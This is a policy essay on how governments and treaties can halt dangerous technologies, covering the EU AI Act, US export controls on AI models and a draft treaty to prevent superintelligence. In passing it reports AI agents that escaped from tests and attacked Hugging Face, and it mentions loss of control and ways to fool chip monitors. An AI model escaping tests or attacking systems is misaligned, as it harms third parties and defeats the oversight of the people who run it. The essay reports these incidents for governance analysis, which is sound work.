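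Aviation regulators also have to judge the risk of disasters too rare to measure in tests. They want any failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flying hours. No manufacturer could fly enough test hours to check that, so engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. If three systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, and a crash requires all three to fail in the same hour, the chance of a crash is one in a billion per hour. This calculation is right only if the failures are independent and the engineers have thought of all of them. On Boeing's 737 MAX, one faulty sensor could cause software to push the nose down, which contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Regulators then grounded the aircraft for 20 months or more, at enormous cost to Boeing, but no one could make such a correction after an existential catastrophe.

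An approval rule can also apply too late in a technology's development. Drug laws apply when a drug is tested on patients or sold, because nobody expects it to harm the public before then. But the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was still testing them. To prevent that kind of accident, a regulator would have to approve the training or the test, not just the product.

### Limits set before the benefits arrive

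It may be easier to agree on a limit before anyone knows who will lose by it. Suppose a new technology has a one-in-ten chance of earning $1 billion a year, and 20 companies are equally likely to be the one that earns it. A ban then costs each company an expected $5 million a year. Once one company has the technology working, a ban would cost that company $1 billion a year, so it will spend much more on lobbying against one.

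The disadvantage of setting a limit early is that people know less about where to put it. In 1958, Congress banned any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, in any amount. The FDA banned cyclamate, a popular sweetener, in 1969 after a study in rats. In 1977 it proposed to ban saccharin for the same reason. But saccharin was by then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, and diabetics and dieters protested. Within months, Congress suspended the ban and required a warning label. Later research suggested that saccharin causes cancer in rats by a mechanism that doesn't operate in people, so Congress was probably right. But it overrode its own rule when people objected, years before it had that evidence.

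The EU changed some of its limits on AI before they took effect. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027, and until August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. The same amendments also tightened the law by banning systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

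Coal supplied about 40% of Britain's electricity in 2012. In 2015 the government announced that coal power stations would close by 2025, and the last one shut in September 2024. A carbon price, cheap gas and wind farms had already closed most of the plants, so by the deadline few owners were left to oppose it. A limit set early seems most likely to last if substitutes are available before it takes effect.

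### Agencies and courts

A government body that has to promote an industry is a poor judge of whether to stop it. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until 1975, when an act of Congress split the jobs between separate agencies. Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power until after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Its replacement, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, is much more independent. In 2024 it refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because an active fault might run beneath it. The government wanted more nuclear power and the owner had a large, finished reactor standing idle, but neither could simply overrule the authority.

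A government can take away a regulator's independence. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed a member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress had set up to be independent of the president.

Judges are harder to dismiss, and they can act for people whom ministers ignore. In 2013 Urgenda, a Dutch environmental group, and almost 900 citizens sued the Dutch government, which was planning to cut emissions by at most 17% from 1990 levels by 2020. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order to cut them by at least 25%, on the grounds that dangerous climate change threatened the rights to life and to private and family life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The government's measures included closing one coal plant early. Emissions in 2020 were about 25% below their 1990 level, partly because of the pandemic.

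Urgenda is good evidence that a court can make a government do more about a known danger. But the case took six years, and the court could set a number only because scientists and governments had already agreed that rich countries should cut emissions by 25% to 40%. No such figure exists for AI or virus research. Courts are also less willing to give orders to a company. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45% by 2030, but an appeal court cancelled the order in 2024 because it could not determine a percentage for a single company.

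In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that states have a legal duty to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state that fails to protect the climate, for instance by licensing or subsidising fossil fuels, may be breaking international law and may owe compensation. The opinion isn't binding and didn't stop anything by itself. It will probably matter most in national courts, where people suing their own governments can now cite it.

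### The European Commission's power over AI models

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained powers to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that make general-purpose models. According to Help Net Security, it can demand technical documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines. *Article 93* of the Act also allows it to "request" that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can first hold talks with the company and make the company's promises binding.

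A company that refused such a request would risk a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For Anthropic, 3% would be about $2 billion, based on its revenue in mid-2026. A company that expected a model to earn much more than the fine might prefer to pay it.

As of early December 2026, the Commission had only requested information and had not withdrawn or restricted any model. It sent its first formal requests in late August, on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* and on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some requests concerned safety and outside testing, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training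 data. In September a spokesman said that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this as the first public mention of a recall in connection with actual incidents.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November that she had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that escaped from tests. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. The power to stop a model is of little use if the authority learns late that it needs to act. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against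 both companies in December or January, at least five months after the attack on Hugging Face.

Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during tests. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the companies might still have broken the law by failing to assess the risks of their internal research. Even a recall would only take a model off the European market, and the company could keep training its successor in California.

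The Commission has more reason to stop an American model than the American government does, because most of the profits go outside the EU. But it could face retaliation. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that President Trump warned the EU would pay "a very big price" after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google. Researchers and campaign groups urged the Commission to use its powers early, and one of them told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years.

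### Eighteen days in June

The US government, which has no comparable law, stopped two models much faster. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give any foreigner access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. Anthropic couldn't tell its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details, but the company understood that officials had heard of a way around Fable's safeguards.

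According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, the information had come from a researcher at Amazon, whose chief executive passed it on to officials. On 26 June, Commerce let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, after what Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, describes as a review of national security concerns. Anthropic's staff had travelled to Washington to argue their case, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

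One cabinet secretary stopped a valuable product in an evening and allowed it again 18 days later. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls this use of export law unprecedented, because the government treated giving someone access to a model as an export. A court might have disagreed with that interpretation, but the dispute ended before any court ruled.

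Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, argues that the government never chose between two standards for controlling AI models. The narrower standard would control a model only if it let an enemy do more than existing models already allow, while the broader one would control any model with a dangerous ability, however common. Anthropic relied on the narrower standard when it objected that rival models could find the same software flaws. Hoefer finds the broader standard harder to dismiss than its critics admit, since no one can recall an ability once it has spread. It is also easier to apply, because officials needn't know what every other model can do. The government already tests frontier models but hasn't published which results lead to which restrictions.

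Engadget's *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic agreed the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* objects that a few people acted behind closed doors on reports nobody else could read. Such secrecy is a problem for safety as well as fairness, because an official who can block a model without giving reasons can also allow it without giving reasons, and companies will lobby that official instead of fixing the fault.

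American states have weaker powers. California's frontier AI law of 2025 makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but doesn't let an official block a model.

### Bodies for future people

Courts and agencies mostly protect people who are already alive. *The economics of human extinction* (2026), an Australian Treasury lecture on why governments spend too little on survival, describes future people as stakeholders who can't vote, sue or buy insurance. Government economists' usual practice of discounting the future adds to this neglect. At a discount rate of 5% a year, one life today counts for more than eight billion lives in 500 years.

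Three countries have appointed someone to speak for future generations. Israel's parliament created a commission in 2001 whose head could comment on bills and, in practice, delay them by asking for time to study them. Legislators complained about the cost and the interference, left the post empty when the first term ended in 2006, and later abolished it. Hungary's ombudsman for future generations, who took office in 2008, could investigate complaints, demand documents and take part in court cases. In 2012 a new constitution reduced the post to a deputy of the general ombudsman, with less power and fewer staff.

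Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. The commissioner can review what public bodies do and recommend changes but cannot enforce them, though a body that rejects the advice must explain why. The first commissioner opposed a motorway around Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion. In 2019 the Welsh government cancelled it, against a planning inspector's advice, because of the cost and the damage to wildlife. The commissioner probably made that decision easier.

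The Israeli case suggests that a body with the power to delay legislation is at risk because it annoys the legislators who can abolish it. Three cases are too few to establish that parliaments tolerate such a body only while it is weak. The Hungarian government also reorganised all its ombudsmen at once, so it may not have been targeting this one.

### How the Amish decide

Amish communities, which have about 400,000 members in North America, consider how a technology would affect the community before they accept it. Each church district of a few dozen families has its own rules, and members must agree to them before taking communion. Leaders may let a few people try a new device while others watch the effects. Most districts let members ride in other people's cars but forbid them to own one, because car ownership would scatter families that now live close together. Many ban telephones at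 home but allow a shared one in an outdoor hut.

The Amish have done without cars and mains electricity for about a century, and most of their children choose to stay. They are a serious counterexample to the idea that nobody gives up useful technology without a disaster. They have also avoided having to accept or reject each machine outright, since they can allow its use while limiting who owns it.

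But the method probably can't scale to a nation. Members of an Amish community know one another, share a religion and can shun anyone who breaks the rules, while those who disagree can leave for an ordinary American life nearby. A country can't offer its dissenters such an easy way out. The Amish also depend on a society that made different choices. They use its hospitals, sell to its customers and rely on its army, so they never face the military competition that drives states to adopt new weapons. And their restraint protects them only from the technology they give up, not from dangers created by others, such as a pandemic that starts in a laboratory.

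### Veto points

A *veto point* is a place where somebody can block a decision, such as a second legislative chamber, a president or a court. If a decision needs the agreement of k bodies, and each agrees with an independent probability a, it goes through with probability

aᵏ

If five bodies must consent and each has an 80% chance of doing so, the chance that all five consent is 33%. A company that needs five permits to build a new kind of reactor will therefore probably not build it, and a government that needs the consent of five bodies to close an old coal plant will probably not close it. Each extra veto point favours whatever happens when nobody acts, as the last column of the table shows.

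| Institution | Who can stop something | Who can overrule them | Valuable thing stopped | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug approval | FDA officials | Courts, Congress | Thalidomide | The drug stays off the market |
| Japan's nuclear regulator | Its commissioners | Courts; parliament, by changing the law | One finished reactor | The reactor stays shut |
| Dutch courts | Judges, if someone sues | A higher court | Part of the output of coal plants | Emissions continue |
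| EU AI Act | The Commission | EU courts | Nothing yet | The model stays on sale |
| US export controls | The commerce secretary | The president, courts | Two AI models, for 18 days | The model stays on sale |
| Welsh commissioner | Nobody; the commissioner advises | Ministers | Perhaps a motorway | The project continues |
| Amish district | Its members and leaders | Nobody, but members can leave | Car ownership | Members keep to the existing rules |

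In the clearest successes in the table, inaction was enough to stop the technology. When a technology is already in use, its owners need only one ally with the power to block restrictions. In 2009 the US House of Representatives passed a bill to cap carbon emissions, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have forbidden companies to release AI models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm, but the governor vetoed it.

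One remedy is to make permissions expire, as EU pesticide approvals do, so that an established technology needs fresh approval. But in 2023, when the approval of the weedkiller glyphosate was running out, member states couldn't reach the required majority for or against renewal, and the Commission renewed it for ten years. An expiry date changes the outcome only if the technology has to stop when decision-makers fail to agree.

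AI companies don't need a licence to train a model in the United States, so American veto points currently protect them. A licensing law would have to get through every veto point once, but after that the same veto points would hinder any attempt to weaken it.

### The costs of stopping too much

A strong power to stop dangerous technology will sometimes stop good technology. Nuclear power is probably where this has done the most harm. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths since 1971, mainly by replacing coal, whose smoke causes heart and lung disease. Many countries nonetheless made reactors very hard to build, or closed them early.

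After Fukushima, Germany decided to close all its reactors. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that this was costing about $12 billion a year. Most of the cost came from roughly 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution, because coal plants had replaced much of the lost power. The World Health Organization estimates that the Chernobyl accident will eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to it. On those figures, the closures would have saved lives only if they prevented an accident on the scale of Chernobyl in Germany about every four years. The 2019 estimate depends on what would otherwise have replaced the reactors, and the cost falls as Germany burns less coal, but the estimate would have to be far too high for the policy to be justified on safety grounds.

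Drug approval has similar drawbacks. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the stricter American law of 1962 had more than halved the number of new medicines, though the number had already been falling before it passed.

These costs are a strong argument against making every developer prove safety, but a weaker one against giving a government any power to stop a technology. Nuclear regulators went wrong partly because their job was to judge reactors without counting the harm from the coal that would be burned instead. A law can require a comparison with alternatives, as the EU's chemicals law does. It can also require officials to publish an estimate of the deaths a refusal would cause, which people harmed by excessive caution could cite in court.

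A mistaken stop is also easier to reverse than an existential catastrophe, though it can still be hard to reverse. Japan has restarted some of the reactors it shut after Fukushima, but Germany has begun dismantling its own. The strictest burden of proof therefore seems justified only for dangers that could end civilisation, which no reactor accident could do. Officials would still have to decide which technologies posed such a danger, and the companies developing them would contest their decisions.

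## Making an international halt hold

A government can ban a dangerous technology for companies in its own country, but not for their foreign rivals. When each country would stop only if the others did too, they need an agreement that survives changes of government and lets every member check that the others are complying. The agreement needs a definition of what it bans, ways to detect and punish breaches, a reason for countries to join, a policy towards those that stay out, and a rule for ending or relaxing it.

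### The parts of an agreement

A treaty can define what it bans by purpose or by a measurable limit. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans any toxic chemical that a country makes or keeps for use as a weapon, so it covers poisons nobody has invented yet. But inspectors can't see a purpose, and many of these chemicals have civilian uses. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and seismologists could estimate a test's yield from a distance. A numerical limit is easier to check, but it goes out of date if engineers learn to do more harm while staying below it.

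Detection and penalties can partly make up for each other. Suppose a country gains G if it cheats undetected and loses P if the others catch it in time, which happens with probability d. Cheating pays when

(1 − d) × G > d × P

which is true when d is below G/(G + P). If the gain equals the penalty, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter. If the gain is ten times the penalty, the chance has to be 91%. A country that expects cheating to bring it lasting military superiority sees a very large G, so it would have to be almost sure of being caught.

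Countries also have to detect cheating early enough to respond. A country's breakout time is how long it would take to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb after deciding to cheat, not counting the time to build the weapon. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program, and other countries lifted sanctions in return. The limits lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year, and international inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to them. Verification worked, but the United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and Iran then exceeded the limits.

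The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, offers help with civilian nuclear power to countries that forgo the bomb. Almost every country joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and acquired nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and UN sanctions haven't made it disarm. The world has so far survived these exceptions, but it might not survive even one if a technology could kill everyone no matter who built it.

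An end date can make an agreement easier to sign, but it also lets opponents get rid of it just by waiting. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed only one extension and expired in February 2026.

### Whether treaties achieve their aims

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 statistical studies of treaties of all kinds and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. *Most existing international treaties do not work*, a summary by Global Strategy Lab, the group behind the review, lists five fields without measurable progress: the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and the sea, and security.

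York University's *Do international treaties actually work?* (2022) reports that enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only one of the four design choices examined that seemed able to make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. It also reports that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results of any treaty, including an association with more child labour. Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, suggests that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that little will happen if they break them.

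*Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that members of the World Trade Organization exchange concessions, so a country that loses from another's breach has a reason to bring a case. A halt to a catastrophic technology would lack this advantage. It would be closer to disarmament, because no tariff could compensate the other members for a breach. One country's breach of a disarmament treaty can endanger all the others, so such treaties rely on independent inspection.

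The review has several limitations. There are more than 250,000 treaties, and the studies covered 53, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* Governments also choose which treaties to join. If those with worsening problems are keener to sign, a harmless treaty will look harmful. Researchers usually need countries outside a treaty for comparison, but nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol. An average for environmental treaties can also hide a success like that one.

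The result on enforcement has a similar weakness, because governments may accept penalties only in treaties they already intend to keep. The result is still a good reason to distrust a halt without penalties, but it is weaker evidence that adding penalties would make a halt work.

Hoffman and colleagues also found that successful treaties worked mainly through social pressure and changing norms rather than through slower legal processes. In a summary for Democracy Without Borders, Hoffman reports much smaller effects from ratification and none from a treaty's entry into force. Such norms could discourage most scientists from working on a banned technology but would do little to stop a secret government programme.

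### A draft treaty on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is one of the most detailed designs for a halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, where two of the leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The draft agreement bans any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test for that ability before a system exists, so in practice the draft limits how much computation developers can use to train a model.

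| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, to train an existing model further | Banned |

DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of the time, had taken about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would have applied to models that companies were already training. People could have kept using existing models.

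Within 120 days, members would have to move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Running at half their top speed, they manage about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. To reach the banned level, they would need

10²⁴ / (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years

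Someone could therefore own a small, unmonitored cluster without being able to do much that the treaty forbids.

Better training methods would undermine this calculation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After four years at that rate, 16 chips could do in nine days what now takes them two years. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general AI more capable or much cheaper to train, enable training across many small sites, or improve AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

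To check compliance with the research limits, officials would interview researchers, follow where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to track many of them. Scher and colleagues say they are "not excited" about restricting research but see no alternative.

At first, the United States and China would be the only members of an executive council, and each would have a veto. Countries that joined the agreement could buy and use AI chips under supervision, and those that stayed out could not buy them from members. Members could use sanctions, then cyberattacks, and as a last resort military strikes against anyone who tried to build superintelligence, inside or outside the agreement. A member could leave with a year's notice, but would first have to surrender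 or disable its large chip clusters. The agreement would have no end date. The conditions Scher and colleagues suggest for relaxing it include years of successful research on making AI do what people intend.

### Where the draft is weakest

Members could demand entry to a suspicious site within 24 hours, but only if the executive council agreed unanimously. The United States and China could therefore each veto inspections of their own sites. Both would still have satellites and spies, and a refusal would look suspicious, but the two countries most able to cheat should not be able to block inspections. Negotiators could fix this by copying the older Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it.

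Hidden chips are a harder problem. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about one with 1,000. At the speed assumed above, 1,000 chips would reach the banned level in about 12 days, so a government could break the central rule with a facility that others might never find. One illegal model of that size probably wouldn't be superintelligent. The larger worry is a secret programme that trains many models and improves its methods along the way.

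The draft also assumes that existing models are safe to keep running. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought those models did not obviously seem capable of speeding up AI research very much. A year later, Amodei wrote that AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. If he is right, inspectors would need to monitor both new training and what people use existing models for.

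The threat of military strikes might deter a small country, but would hardly deter the United States or China. Under the draft, members promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression, but a nuclear power whose data centres had just been bombed could not be relied on to keep that promise. Between the United States and China, the agreement would have to rest mainly on each government's fear of the technology and of restarting the race. If both believe in the danger, the race is a stag hunt, in which each prefers to stop if the other does. Their fear may then be enough as long as each can see that the other has stopped.

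Scher and colleagues accept that neither the United States nor China is yet worried enough to sign an agreement. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, another country might catch up in a couple of years.

### Building the switch before deciding to use it

An earlier proposal by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, who also worked on the draft treaty, requires less agreement. Their *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to restrict dangerous AI internationally. Governments would build this capacity first and could decide later whether to halt.

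Both plans would need much the same chip registers, monitoring equipment and trained inspectors. The treaty is for governments that have concluded that AI development must stop, whereas a government could begin work on the Off Switch believing only that it might reach that conclusion one day. An American official who expects AI to turn out well could therefore still support the Off Switch as a precaution.

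If governments wait until they are alarmed to develop monitoring equipment, it might not be ready in time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for secure monitoring devices inside chips. Without these devices, a government in a hurry would have to station inspectors beside the chips or switch the chips off, which would also mean losing the benefits of safe AI.

The proposal's drawback is that governments might create a way to halt AI development and never use it. Companies could even justify continuing by saying that someone could stop them later. Meanwhile, more firms would come to depend on AI and more investors would stand to lose from a halt. The proposal would be stronger if governments agreed in advance on which findings would trigger a halt, though they could still ignore their own rule.

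A switch that one country could use against another would also be dangerous. Scher and colleagues mention kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chip clusters. The switches would discourage either country from leaving the agreement, but a hacker, or a frightened official acting by mistake, could use them to destroy much of a country's computing power.

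### How the option to stop could disappear

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists 15 developments that would leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to, and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | More efficient algorithms; a new way of building AI that needs far less computation, or gains in ability from running models for longer; training, releasing or losing control of a catastrophically dangerous model |
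| Difficult to reverse | Chips nobody can trace; more chipmakers; training spread over many sites; failed research limits; public dependence on AI; a world with more rival powers |
| Reversible | Ways to fool chip monitors; lobbying by AI companies; refusal of inspections; unwillingness to enforce |

Training a dangerous model is among the hardest things to halt because people can easily copy and run the finished model. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a few chips can run it. The largest openly released models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. A company could delete its model in good faith and have no way to prove to another country that no copy remained.

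More efficient algorithms make the other problems worse. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. At the top of that range, an ability that would take the draft treaty's 16 unmonitored chips two years to reach would take them 12 days after one year of progress. The wide range also makes it hard to set a safe limit in advance.

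Barnett recommends tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated in a few factories, developing monitoring devices, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and talking to China. He describes these as cheap compared with a halt. Even someone who doubts the case for a halt has reason to support tracking chips, because it would also help governments enforce existing export controls.

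But none of these measures stops anyone from training a dangerous model, a step Barnett considers almost impossible to undo. Reports to the government would at best give a warning. Barnett says that nobody knows where the points of no return lie, and concludes that governments should act early. This argument is reasonable for cheap precautions but weaker for an expensive halt, because people could make it at any stage of any technology's development.

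### Making a leader's promises credible

A country may also fear what its rival would do with a technology that worked perfectly. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider an American lead in AI so large that it would threaten other countries' survival. A threatened country might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean that the United States would build the AI but show convincingly that it would not use it to threaten other countries' existence, which is narrower than slowing AI.

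They identify two reasons why an ordinary promise would fail. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a country might keep its word while breaking it would have serious consequences, but not once AI had made the country far stronger than everyone else. The second, the type shift problem, is that intentions change, because voters elect new leaders and power can corrupt existing ones. Even if one president's promise is sincere, China can infer little from it about what the next president will do.

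One response is to increase the penalty for breaking the promise, for instance by making the promise in public. Patell and Guest doubt this would be enough by itself, since American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival. They describe a stronger option called a foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes the threat very difficult or impossible to carry out.

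A rival is easier to reassure if it is uncertain how powerful AI will be and who will get it first. The chance that the United States would use AI to destroy a rival's independence is the product of three chances: that AI can give a country that much power, that the United States gets that power first, and that it then uses it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival would attack if it put the total above 20%. If it were certain of the first two, it would attack if it put the chance of American aggression above 20%. If it put each of the first two at 50%, it would attack only if it put the chance of aggression above 80%.

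A promise not to abuse powerful AI doesn't reduce the risk that the AI escapes human control, so such a promise can't replace a halt. It could, however, help prevent a war while governments negotiate a halt. Any body that governments set up to enforce the halt might itself change once it had the power to overrule everyone.

### The danger of a body that can stop anything

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the best-known argument for creating such power. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He argues that if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from common materials, somebody among billions of people with a wide range of motives would have used one.

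Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become able to reliably stop small groups from acting in secret and to solve global problems together. In his most extreme illustration of how they might stop such groups, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and officials watch for anyone making a weapon. He doesn't recommend building this now, and he accepts that it could make tyranny easier.

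That is also the strongest objection to a halt with worldwide enforcement. An organisation that can inspect any laboratory and call for force against any country could protect its leaders or crush their critics. If its rule became permanent, the loss could be as great as from the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the organisation cuts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from 0.5% to 0.1% but adds a 0.5% yearly risk of permanent tyranny. The organisation then does more harm than good if such a tyranny is more than 80% as bad as the catastrophe.

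Carlsmith also worries about concentrated power, and that restraint by democracies could let an authoritarian rival take the lead. These worries conflict, because the surest way to keep such a rival from continuing is a strong international authority, which would itself concentrate power. An agreement led by the United States and China would also give the Chinese government a veto over research in other countries.

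Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous. They write that if a company builds superintelligence that obeys its owners, between one and ten people might control it. This is a good reply to anyone who expects superintelligence soon. Someone who doubts that would be weighing a speculative danger against surveillance powers that would exist from the day the treaty took effect.

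A better reply is that a halt doesn't need power over everything. Frontier AI still depends on large numbers of specialised chips from a few factories, so inspectors can watch data centres and leave homes alone. This approach would not work for a virus that someone could make in a small laboratory, and it would stop working for AI if algorithms improved until a home computer could train a dangerous model. Delay therefore makes a halt harder to enforce and more threatening to freedom, which seems to be the best argument for acting while a narrow mandate is still enough.

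Shared control protects against abuse, but it can also prevent a body from acting, as the vetoes in the draft treaty show. A sensible compromise would let a minority of members order an inspection, since an unnecessary one does little harm, but require broad agreement for sanctions or force, since an unnecessary air strike could start a war.

Expiry dates have the same mixed effect. If the whole agreement lapses unless members renew it, one reluctant government can restart the race. Members could instead keep the ban in force until they agree to lift it, but let the powers to search buildings and monitor researchers expire every few years unless members vote to renew them. If the vote failed, the ban would be harder to enforce, but no official could keep those powers by default.

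### What exists and what is missing

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Draft limits on training | A body able to update them quickly |
| Detection | Satellites and intelligence that can find large data centres; early versions of chip monitors | Secure monitors, and a way to find small sites and prove that a model is gone |
| Penalties | Sanctions and chip export controls | Penalties that would deter a great power |
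| Reasons to join | A concentrated supply of chips that members could share | American and Chinese agreement to use it this way |
| Non-members | Export controls | Agreement on how far to go against a country that refuses |
| Ending or relaxing | Model clauses from arms treaties | An agreed test of when the technology is safe |

Engineers could probably build much of the missing equipment within a few years if governments paid for it. It may never be possible to prove that nobody has kept a copy of a model, which is a strong reason to stop before anyone trains one too dangerous to keep. Closing most of the other gaps depends on political will. The US–China dialogue announced in September is a place to discuss them, but it doesn't commit either country to stop anything.

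Political will can return faster than a lost technical option. In 1983 President Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire. Less than five years later, he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty requiring both countries to destroy all their intermediate-range land-based missiles. Each country then stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for 13 years.
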